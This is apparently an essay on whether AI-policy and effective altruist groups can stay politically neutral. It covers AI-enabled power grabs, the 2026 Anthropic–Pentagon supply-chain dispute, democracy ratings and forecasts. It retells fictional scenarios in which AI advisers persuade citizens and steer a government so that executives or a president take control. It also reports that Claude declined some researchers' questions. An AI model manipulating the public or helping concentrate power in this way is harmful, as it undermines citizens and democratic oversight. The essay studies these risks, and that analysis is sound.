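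Letting a government decide which systems are neutral would be riskier. Officials might approve of systems that agree with them, and the next administration could use the same power to impose the opposite views. Liberals have reason to worry about official pressure on speech too. In his opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Gorsuch notes that in September 2025 the chairman of the agency that licenses broadcasters threatened companies with "additional work" after objecting to a late-night host's remarks.

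If a group warned about presidents with robot armies but ignored companies with political agendas, conservatives would have good reason to think its safeguards protected only liberals. Taking both dangers seriously is fairer and follows from the group's own account of the problem.

### Invented companies and institutions

Writers can also discuss the danger without naming anyone by inventing the offenders. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours includes a story about a company, Apex AI, with a note that the story's companies and institutions are fictional and that no particular real actors are in mind. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development into "Project Fortress", run by a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and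 AI advisers.

By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, plan a merger that would give the new company 60% of the computing power behind American AI, and the president proposes to block it. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers argue for it persuasively. By 2035 the executives could seize the council openly, but they don't need to, because their systems already steer every major decision.

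A story like this lets readers of any party think about how power could shift without first having to defend or attack a politician. It also shows that a country could lose control of its government without a coup or any single dramatic crime, which a list of bad leaders wouldn't show. And 80,000 Hours avoids accusing a real company of something it hasn't done.

But in Hadshar's story, the executives take control and the president fails to stop them, so a reader might conclude that the main remedy is a stronger president. Elsewhere, her article does discuss robots loyal to a head of state. In one of Davidson and colleagues' fictional scenarios, the offender is an unnamed head of state. He puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps a huge AI workforce for himself, which he uses to win landslide elections, watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He then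 stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power to justify emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

Neither story shows how likely a real president is to try this, or whether today's courts and Congress could stop him. Someone deciding how much money to spend on the problem needs at least rough answers to both questions, and can get them only by looking at real governments.

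## Taking sides for and against particular governments

In Washington, calling the Chinese government a threat to freedom is much less controversial than calling the president one. One influential plan for preventing AI-enabled authoritarianism, which is for democracies to build the most powerful AI first and then stay ahead, relies on that judgement about China.

### Keeping democracies ahead of China

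In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a plan he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of advanced chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its opponents would be better off accepting this deal than competing. Anthropic has taken a similar position. After the Paris AI summit in 2025, it listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the subjects needing more attention.

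In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel about the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He worried that too few people would have "fingers on the button", much as Davidson worries about robot armies that obey one person. So Amodei wants democracies to lead autocracies in AI, but he also wants limits on how democratic governments use it.

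The plan openly takes sides between governments, but Americans seldom call it partisan, because politicians in both parties want to stay ahead of China. Even opponents of the Trump administration appeal to this goal. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials criticised the administration's treatment of Anthropic in October 2026, warning that it could deprive the United States of advanced AI in its competition with China. A US charity can campaign against Chinese access to chips and still be nonpartisan and electorally neutral, since both norms concern American parties and candidates, though this may not reassure an effective altruist in China.

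### What the strategy assumes

The plan assumes that the leading democracy will stay democratic. If it doesn't, the coalition will have given a would-be dictator the best AI in the world.

It also assumes that democracies can hold their lead. A rival could steal a model, copy published methods or learn to make its own chips. A lead of a few months might leave the coalition no time to do anything except keep racing.

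The last assumption is that a lead makes abuse less likely. Supporters can argue that a country comfortably ahead has time to test its systems and can deter attacks. But a government can also use surveillance tools and weapons built against China on its own citizens, and companies in a race have an excuse to skip safety tests. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

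An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose the strategy raises the democracies' chance of winning the race from 50% to 70%, and that a Chinese victory would lead to lasting dictatorship 80% of the time and an American victory 20% of the time. The strategy then reduces the overall risk of dictatorship from 50% to 38%. But if American institutions are so weak that an American victory would lead to lasting dictatorship 60% of the time, the strategy only reduces the risk from 70% to 66%. If racing also adds five percentage points of risk through haste, the strategy is still worthwhile in the first case but does more harm than good in the second.

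### The exchange on the EA Forum

In 2025 a commenter on the EA Forum raised this problem about the Trump administration. He argued that effective altruists who feared an illiberal government would be in power when AGI arrived should press Amodei to stop promoting the entente and to cut ties with national security companies such as Palantir, which makes data analysis software. He thought effective altruists had a comparative advantage in this because they moved in the same circles as the people running Anthropic.

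Another user doubted that cutting ties with Palantir would do much to delay AGI, or that Anthropic's leaders would act against their own interests. He also saw a real risk of very bad outcomes if China won the race. Even in the worst case, he expected the United States to remain somewhat less dictatorial than China, and thought it might recover fairly quickly. He conceded that the United States had often intervened in other countries' affairs, with mixed results, even while democratic.

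The first commenter answered that this optimism relied on institutional inertia, which might fail if AGI gave leaders a way to become dictators. This is a good reply, since AI could free a president from needing officials and soldiers who might refuse to help. But it doesn't show that a Chinese lead would be any safer, because AI could do the same for China's leaders.

Forum user SiebeRozendal added that an administration trying to entrench itself would have a reason to rush towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before it had to hand over power, and might cut corners on safety. Someone else thought this incentive was very weak and saw no evidence of an authoritarian takeover.

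### The two limits that Anthropic kept

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought publicly over the second half of Amodei's view, the limits on democratic governments. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history, most of which neither side disputes.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the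 contract, because it couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't considered, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

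The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two sides mainly disagreed about whether a supplier should have any say.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

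Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that nobody doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

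### The government's case

An army needs to know that its equipment will work in battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to the company's limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

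In a television interview in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. He reasoned that because the department's suppliers include weapons developers, a tool they can't use is a risk to the supply chain. Restrictions that broad would be a serious problem for the military, but the two in the court record are much narrower.

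The government also argued on democratic grounds. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". People who fear AI-enabled coups have reason to take this argument seriously, because Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt one.

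But the evidence of sabotage was weak. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and it backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to models in use. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating by email and told Amodei they were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

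Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She pointed to Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier, but couldn't impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticising it.

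On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the government under the other law, FASCSA. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers interference by "any person", while the law in the California case covers only interference by an "adversary".

The majority asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and deferred to him on national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted evidence of two problems: at one agency Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms. The department feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought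 this law, too, required malicious intent.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |
| Position in late November 2026 | Injunction in force | Exclusion in force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

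The judges disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which the court attributed to the failed negotiations. That is plausible, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment. But the failed negotiations don't explain why Michael complained about the press in his memorandum, or why the original ban covered contractors' business unrelated to the military.

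President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented, so the rulings don't follow party lines exactly.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has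 reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Michael said on 20 November that it wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

It is still unclear whether the department objected to the limits or to Anthropic. Anthropic's rival OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If these terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the department punished Anthropic for limits it then accepted from OpenAI. But the contracts may differ in who decides when a limit applies. Amodei reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's protections were "safety theater".

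### How close Anthropic is to effective altruism

Hegseth's announcement mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism". Anthropic is a company that sells AI, not an effective altruist organisation. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, and no organisation in the movement controls it.

Still, effective altruism has strong personal and financial ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which one estimate on the EA Forum puts at more than $40 billion within a few years. SiebeRozendal wanted people to press the founders to make the pledge legally binding, because only 36% of the deceased original signatories of a similar pledge had kept it. The movement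 can't count on this money, but it could gain a great deal if Anthropic does well, so its members aren't impartial judges of the dispute.

### Conservative critics

Some conservatives see effective altruism as both left-wing and soft on China. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, makes both charges in the opinion article *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*. He calls the movement "a woke crusade against American tech and energy" and compares its members to hippies who wanted to give up America's nuclear weapons to get along with the Soviets. He points out that Moskovitz was one of Biden's biggest donors. He also says that a fellow funded by effective altruists was behind a senator's plan to license AI developers, and that the plan would have given large companies "a cartel to freeze out smaller competitors".

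David Sacks wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was scaring people into supporting rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Amodei replied that Anthropic agreed with much of the administration's AI policy, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

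Erwin's evidence of a political lean is fair, because Moskovitz's donations are real and the movement's own surveys show few conservatives. His claim about China is much weaker, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China, and his critics on the EA Forum thought he was too eager to help the US government compete. Critics have also made the opposite complaint about Anthropic, that it works with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants, as The Decoder notes.

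Erwin also objects that effective altruists care more about all of humanity than about their own neighbours. Many effective altruists try to count everyone's welfare equally, but caring about Chinese people doesn't require wanting the Chinese government to win. He has a stronger point about people who want to slow AI development. If only American companies slowed down, China would probably catch up, so people who favour a slowdown need a plan for getting China to slow down too.

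### Whether the limits stayed neutral

Anthropic's two limits work like a general safeguard. They had been in the military's terms from the start, and agencies began using Claude under Biden, so the limits were not a response to Trump.

If neutrality depends on the reasons for a rule, a president can't make the rule partisan by attacking it. Otherwise any government could make a limit on its power partisan by objecting to it, and nobody could propose such a limit and stay neutral. But the government's objection did make the limits harder to discuss without seeming to take a side. After February 2026, anyone who defended them was contradicting the president as well as giving an opinion about military AI.

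The limits still had support beyond one party. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 former officials had served in administrations of both parties, though the best-known worked for Democratic presidents. Few of these groups had an obvious interest in helping effective altruists, so their support suggests that people could object to the government's conduct for reasons other than party loyalty.

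The limits are not neutral between countries, because they protect Americans but not foreigners from mass surveillance. This fits Amodei's plan to strengthen democracies against their rivals. Anthropic also gave up institutional neutrality by arguing for the limits publicly. Some of its leaders' statements were more political than the limits. In the leaked memo, Amodei reportedly told staff that the department disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't supported Trump. He may have been right, but the claim turned a disagreement about weapons into one about loyalty to the president. Anthropic's political spending gives its opponents another reason to doubt its motives.

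People can check their own neutrality by imagining the parties reversed. Suppose a conservative-led company refused to let a Democratic president use its AI for a lawful military purpose that its leaders considered dangerous. Anyone who supported Anthropic should defend that company's right to refuse, even if they thought its reasons were bad, and anyone who supported Hegseth should let the president punish it.

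The dispute also tests Davidson and colleagues' claim that a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic kept its terms, but the department began moving its work to other suppliers, and Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It could probably survive that loss, since its stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might have given in, and the former officials warned that other companies may now avoid adopting safeguards the Pentagon dislikes.

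## How much democratic decline should end neutrality

The case for an American lead in AI and the case for naming the president as a possible offender both depend on how healthy American democracy is. The main ratings of American democracy fell sharply in 2025. Scholars disagree about how dangerous this is, and the midterm elections of November 2026 went better than many of them had feared.

### What the ratings measure

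V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, asks specialists on each country to score several hundred features of its politics, such as how much the government censors the press. Usually at least five people score each feature independently, and V-Dem combines the results into indices that run from 0 to 1. The United States fell from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025 on the Liberal Democracy Index, which covers courts, legislatures and individual rights as well as elections. No other country fell half as far that year. In its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), V-Dem stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years.

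Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) quotes the report as calling the speed of the decline "unprecedented in modern history". By V-Dem's own figures, that is true of the United States but not of the world. Of 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789, 36 show a bigger one-year fall than the American one. The biggest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

The 0.57 is also only a best estimate. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62, with about a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it. Most of the fall came from weaker limits on the president, a weaker rule of law and less freedom of expression. Specialists score elections only in years when they are held, so the 2025 figure still relies on scores for the 2024 election.

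Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks hundreds of colleagues several times a year to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that the average rating stayed between 60 and 70 throughout Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, then fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025.

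The US rating has partly recovered since then. The 568 political scientists surveyed in Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gave the United States an average rating of 60 that July, close to their recent ratings of Mexico (60) and Poland (63) and far below Canada's 88. Asked to choose a description, 55% said the United States had fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power, while 41% said it had unfair elections and weak checks.

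Other assessments agree. Pew Research Center (2026) compared three sets of ratings, including V-Dem's, and all three showed a notable decline in 2025. For July to October 2026, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one area of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as a serious concern. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the specialists may make the same errors, as Moss's critics said of effective altruists.

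### Doubts about the experts

American political scientists are mostly Democrats, by a ratio of 8.5 to 1 according to one forum post that defends their ratings. The post argues that this matters little because the experts' ratings also moved under Biden and because the survey asks about procedures rather than policies.

But procedures can be partisan too. Nine in ten political scientists in the July survey called *Trump v. Slaughter* a threat to democracy. A political scientist who shared Chief Justice Roberts's view of the case would probably have given the country a higher rating, and no survey can establish which idea of democracy is better.

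Still, the experts mostly object to Trump and politicians close to him, rather than to Republicans in general. They expect a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026) describes a separate survey of federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors, which also found serious concern. Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs Bright Line Watch, said that experts "across the political spectrum" shared it.

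Experts are less reliable when they predict events. Bright Line Watch has found that their forecasts are usually too gloomy, and it now publishes a version that corrects for this. Its October 2026 survey came just before an election that provided another test of their forecasts.

### The 2026 midterms

Before the midterms, the Trump administration tried to impose new rules on postal voting, voter identification and proof of citizenship, and sued states to get their voter lists. Federal courts blocked all these efforts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026). Fears that federal agents would seize ballots or appear at polling places did not come true. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Trump at first accepted the results but later went back to alleging cheating without evidence.

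In *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, Nyhan told Langfitt (2026) that most political scientists in Bright Line Watch's survey had expected prominent Republicans to deny the results. Election specialists made better predictions. In *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere*, Rakich (2026) reported that they thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result.

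In September, the political scientist Frances Lee published predictions that she called "falsifiable optimism". She expected a normal midterm, in which redrawn districts wouldn't save the president's party and most losers would concede. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), she concluded that she had been too cautious. For example, Republicans in North Carolina had redrawn the map to win 11 of the state's 14 House seats, but Democrats seemed likely to win 10.

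Lee's record deserves respect because she said beforehand what would prove her wrong. But as Nyhan pointed out, the Democrats won by a margin that was hard to deny, so a close election would have been a tougher test. Her predictions were also about elections, whereas most of the fall in V-Dem's index came from other things. Lee and V-Dem could both be right, because a country can hold a fair election while its president is escaping the control of courts and Congress.

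Political scientists also disagree about why the election went well. WAMC's *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* (2026) describes one group that sees American government drifting towards authoritarianism and another that expects decentralised elections to contain even an extreme president. Steven Levitsky, a Harvard professor who studies how democracies fail, gave much of the credit to lawyers and courts that resisted the administration. He expected Trump to keep trying, with less success. The White House said Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections.

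Ordinary voters are a poor guide to how much democratic decline should end neutrality. Before the election, 55% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans expected it to be free and fair. Afterwards, 93% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans thought it had been.

### What forecasters thought

In October 2025, the forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* collected nine forecasts about American democracy. They came from Metaculus (where people compete to make accurate predictions), Manifold (where they bet play money) and Polymarket (where they bet real money). *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* checked them again in March 2026. The two posts give different October figures for some questions, as these five examples show.

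| Forecast | October 2025, first post | October 2025, second post | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* stops classing the US as a democracy before 2030 | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Trump keeps power beyond 2028 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| The US is still a liberal democracy when Trump's term ends | 61% | 69% | 40% |
| Trump's second term ends "democracy as we know it" | 48% | 26% | 23% |

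The second post argued that effective altruists should trust experts over markets on slow democratic decline, because the median forecast had moved by only 3 percentage points while expert ratings fell by 14 points. This comparison is badly flawed because the experts' 14-point fall happened between November 2024 and April 2025, before anyone collected the forecasts. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the experts' average rating rose from 54 to 57. The median forecast also moved by 5 points, not 3, if the first post's October figures are used.

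A commenter raised a more basic objection, that a change in a probability can't be compared with a change on a rating scale. A doctor might lower her rating of a patient's health from 67 to 53 while raising her estimate of his chance of dying this year from 1% to 2%. Both judgements could be right, and comparing them wouldn't show whether the doctor or a betting market understood the patient better.

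A former top trader on Manifold warned that long-term prediction markets misprice unlikely events. Suppose an event trades at 5% but a trader thinks its true chance is 1%. She could bet 95 cents against it to make 5 cents after four years, but she would earn more in a savings account, so she has little reason to correct the price. This makes markets overstate the chance of unlikely disasters, which is the opposite of the second post's complaint. It also doesn't explain Metaculus's forecasts, because people stake no money there.

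Vague questions also make forecasts harder to interpret. In the table, Manifold users became more pessimistic about liberal democracy but slightly more optimistic about "democracy as we know it", probably because the questions had different rules.

Precise events work better. Bright Line Watch and Metaculus run a Democracy Threat Index made up of such events, and 11 of the 37 it was tracking for 2025–2026 had happened by August 2026. They included pardons for at least ten people affiliated with the president and a court holding part of the executive branch in contempt. These events are worrying, but most fall well short of capture, and counting them doesn't show how likely capture is.

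The October post cites a V-Dem analysis in which 73% of episodes of growing authoritarianism since the mid-1990s were later reversed. The post's writer had first claimed that 70% ended in full autocracy, and admitted repeating a supposed expert's figure without checking it. The corrected figure is reassuring, but a reversal can take many years, and none of those earlier governments had AI that could replace its soldiers and officials.

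### Two views of the danger

Early in 2025, someone asked on the EA Forum whether effective altruists should help strengthen American democracy. The post described the first weeks of Trump's second term, when he fired 17 inspectors general, who audit government departments. It argued that members of Congress were afraid to oppose him, partly because Elon Musk might pay to unseat them.

One reader thought most of these fears were extremely unlikely to come true, and did not expect Trump to seriously harass former officials, seek a third term, interfere with free elections or openly defy a court order. The reader also defended the president's right to fire executive staff, on much the same grounds as Roberts later did. The reader distrusted press reports about Trump as well. When Trump said that the military could deal with "radical left lunatics" if they disrupted the election, journalists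 presented this as support for using force against political rivals, but the reader took it as a perhaps unwise offer to protect the vote.

The post's writer answered that a threat can work even if nobody carries it out, because members of Congress who fear harassment may stop checking the president. The sceptical reader agreed that people were afraid but thought the fear was unwarranted, and wanted calmer political language.

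The sceptic's predictions have a mixed record so far. The administration tried to change election rules, but it complied when courts stopped it, and it lost the midterms. But it also prosecuted James Comey, a former head of the FBI, which is the kind of event the sceptic had thought unlikely. Trump's supporters would say that former officials have to obey the law like anyone else, while his critics see the case as retribution.

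Another reader doubted that less democracy would be bad for people, because its effect on economic growth is uncertain. Someone replied that growth isn't the only thing that affects welfare, and that few people would choose the realistic alternative to American democracy, which was a president using the Justice Department to keep opponents off the ballot.

Later in 2025, a commenter on the October post said a leading Manifold forecaster would put the chance of an authoritarian takeover above 5% only after open disobedience of the Supreme Court, or at least an end to the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills. The commenter was more worried because the administration had dismissed senior officers and the military's top lawyers and kept sending troops into American cities, but still thought a coup very unlikely.

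### Fixing a line in advance

The forecaster had named an event that would change his mind. In March 2026, the owner of a landscaping firm in Toronto urged everyone on the forum to do the same. The post borrowed a comparison from a talk about AGI by the philosopher Toby Ord. A climber can clearly see a cloud on a mountain from a distance, but as he walks into it, he can't say at which step it begins.

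Authoritarianism may arrive the same way. Officials' language gets a little harsher, people tolerate a little more intimidation, and each step is defensible as a small change from the last. By the time everyone agrees that democracy is in danger, it may be too late to do much about it. The post therefore asked readers to choose a specific, observable event that would make them give the problem more time or money, and to decide what they would do when it happened.

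A sharp line is useful even though democratic decline has no clear boundary, just as a speed limit is useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at one mile an hour above it. A line stops people from gradually lowering their standards and from treating every bad week as the end of democracy. If a group that wants to be neutral publishes its line before it knows which party's president will cross it, critics will also find it harder to claim that the group chose the line to suit its politics.

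People can easily draw such a line badly. The writer's own, for example, was the moment when a police officer clearing a path through a protest in Toronto hit an elderly woman in the face with his bicycle's handlebar. That is a good reason to be angry with the police, but it is weak evidence about whether Canada's courts and elections still work. The writer also seems to have recognised it as a line only afterwards.

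### Three possible lines

**Open defiance of a final court order** would include a president publicly telling officials to ignore a Supreme Court ruling. This is probably the best of the three, because it applies to presidents of both parties and shows directly that one of the main checks on them has failed. The order must be final because a government can lawfully appeal lower courts' orders and sometimes wins, as Trump did in *Slaughter*.

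Even this line needs careful wording. One question in the Threat Index is whether a president or senior official will tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order. For 2025–2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 19%, while an AI forecasting system called Preseen put it at 67%. Much of the disagreement on such questions was about whether past events already counted. A president could also delay complying, or claim to be obeying while doing very little. A leader who can choose the judges or rewrite the constitution, as Viktor Orbán did in his first year back in power in Hungary, may never need to defy a court.

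**The prosecution of a leading opponent** could happen early enough for people to respond, but it is a poor test of authoritarianism because opposition politicians sometimes commit crimes. The Threat Index's version counts any investigation or prosecution of a former president from the opposing party. Biden's Justice Department crossed that threshold in 2023, when it charged Trump. A better version would require evidence that senior officials had overridden normal procedures to bring the case. The index also has a question about that, which has already resolved as "yes" for 2025–2026, but people who trust the administration may dispute what counts as normal.

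**A president who stays after his term ends.** The former Manifold trader suggested asking whether Trump would still be president on 1 March 2029 without a constitutional amendment. Almost nobody could dispute the answer, but a group that waited until then would speak only after the president had escaped the most important limit on his power. Another commenter warned that proper procedures don't guarantee freedom, since the German parliament passed the Enabling Act that let Hitler rule without parliament.

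The clearest signs of democratic decline tend to come last, so a group could plan different responses to different events. It might publish more about the courts if there is evidence of irregular prosecutions, and oppose the president by name if there is open defiance of the Supreme Court. It should also decide what would bring it back to neutrality, or it may stay in opposition long after the danger has passed.

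### A break-even calculation

Even after drawing a line for when to act, a group still has to judge whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms. Suppose an AI policy group is deciding whether to criticise the president publicly. Let q be the probability of authoritarian capture, meaning that the government escapes the control of voters, courts and Congress unless people resist.

Suppose that speaking out would be worth 10 units if the country is heading for capture and nothing otherwise, so its expected benefit is 10q. Speaking out also costs the group 2 units of influence with officials. If capture occurs, the group loses that influence anyway, so the cost only counts in the other case and comes to 2(1 − q) on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how the decision works. The group should speak out if

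10q > 2(1 − q)

which is true when q is above 1/6, or about 17%. At 10%, the expected benefit is 1 unit and the cost is 1.8, so the group should stay quiet. At 25%, the benefit is 2.5 and the cost is 1.5, so it should speak.

Now suppose that speaking out is ten times less effective. The benefit falls to q, and the group should speak only if

q > 2(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 2/3. That is higher than any of the forecasts in the table imply, even the 60% chance in March 2026 that the United States would no longer be a liberal democracy when Trump's term ended. If speaking out were instead ten times *more* effective than in the original example, the threshold would be about 2%, and even fairly optimistic people should speak.

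So two people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about neutrality if they have different views of what criticism achieves. That difference could easily matter more than whether q is 10% or 20%. The other assumptions matter less. For instance, if a quiet group kept its influence even under a captured government, the threshold would rise only from 1/6 to 1/5.

Speaking out may also become less effective as the danger grows. Suppose that q is 10% today and speaking out is worth 10 units, but that by the time q reaches 30%, the press and courts are weaker and speaking out is worth only 2. The threshold for speaking out then rises from 1/6 to 1/2. By this calculation, the group should stay quiet both times, even though it might have done more good by speaking in between. This is the best argument for acting before the danger is obvious, but it assumes that early criticism works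 well, and nobody has a good estimate of how much a small research group's criticism changes what a president, a judge or a voter does.

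## How effective altruist organisations have handled politics

Effective altruist organisations have had to make rules about politics without knowing how much public criticism achieves. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has kept posts about candidates off the front page of its forum. People involved in an unofficial event say CEA also kept talks on democracy out of one of its conferences. By contrast, Effektiv Spenden, which advises donors in Germany, opened a fund to defend democracy in 2024.

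### The EA Forum's front page

Gertler published the EA Forum's policy on politics in August 2020, three months before a US presidential election. The policy doesn't ban any subject, but moderators put some posts in a "Personal Blog" category, which the homepage hides by default. Readers can still find these posts in the full list or on the writer's profile, or change their settings to show them on the homepage.

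| Kind of post | On the front page? |
|---|---|
| Argues for or against a candidate | No |
| Asks neutrally what people think of a candidate | No |
| Discusses a policy barely connected to the movement's main causes, such as a politician's view on gun rights | No |
| Describes a general system for scoring any candidate | Yes |
| Discusses a policy tied to a main cause, such as Canadian foreign aid | Yes |

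Neutral questions about a candidate stay off the front page because the answers would mostly be arguments for or against that person. According to a comment on Moss's essay, the policy exists because other movements that became political had often spent more and more of their time on politics and lost their focus.

One EA Forum reader asked about posts on vote-pairing, in which voters in different places agree to vote for each other's preferred candidate. Vote-pairing is a general election tactic, but people usually design these schemes to help a particular candidate or party. The moderators replied that such a post would be fine, since nobody can discuss political reform without considering who might benefit. They would keep a post off the front page only if it praised a reform purely because it would help one party. They were therefore judging the reasons people gave for a reform, even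 if its effects might favour one side.

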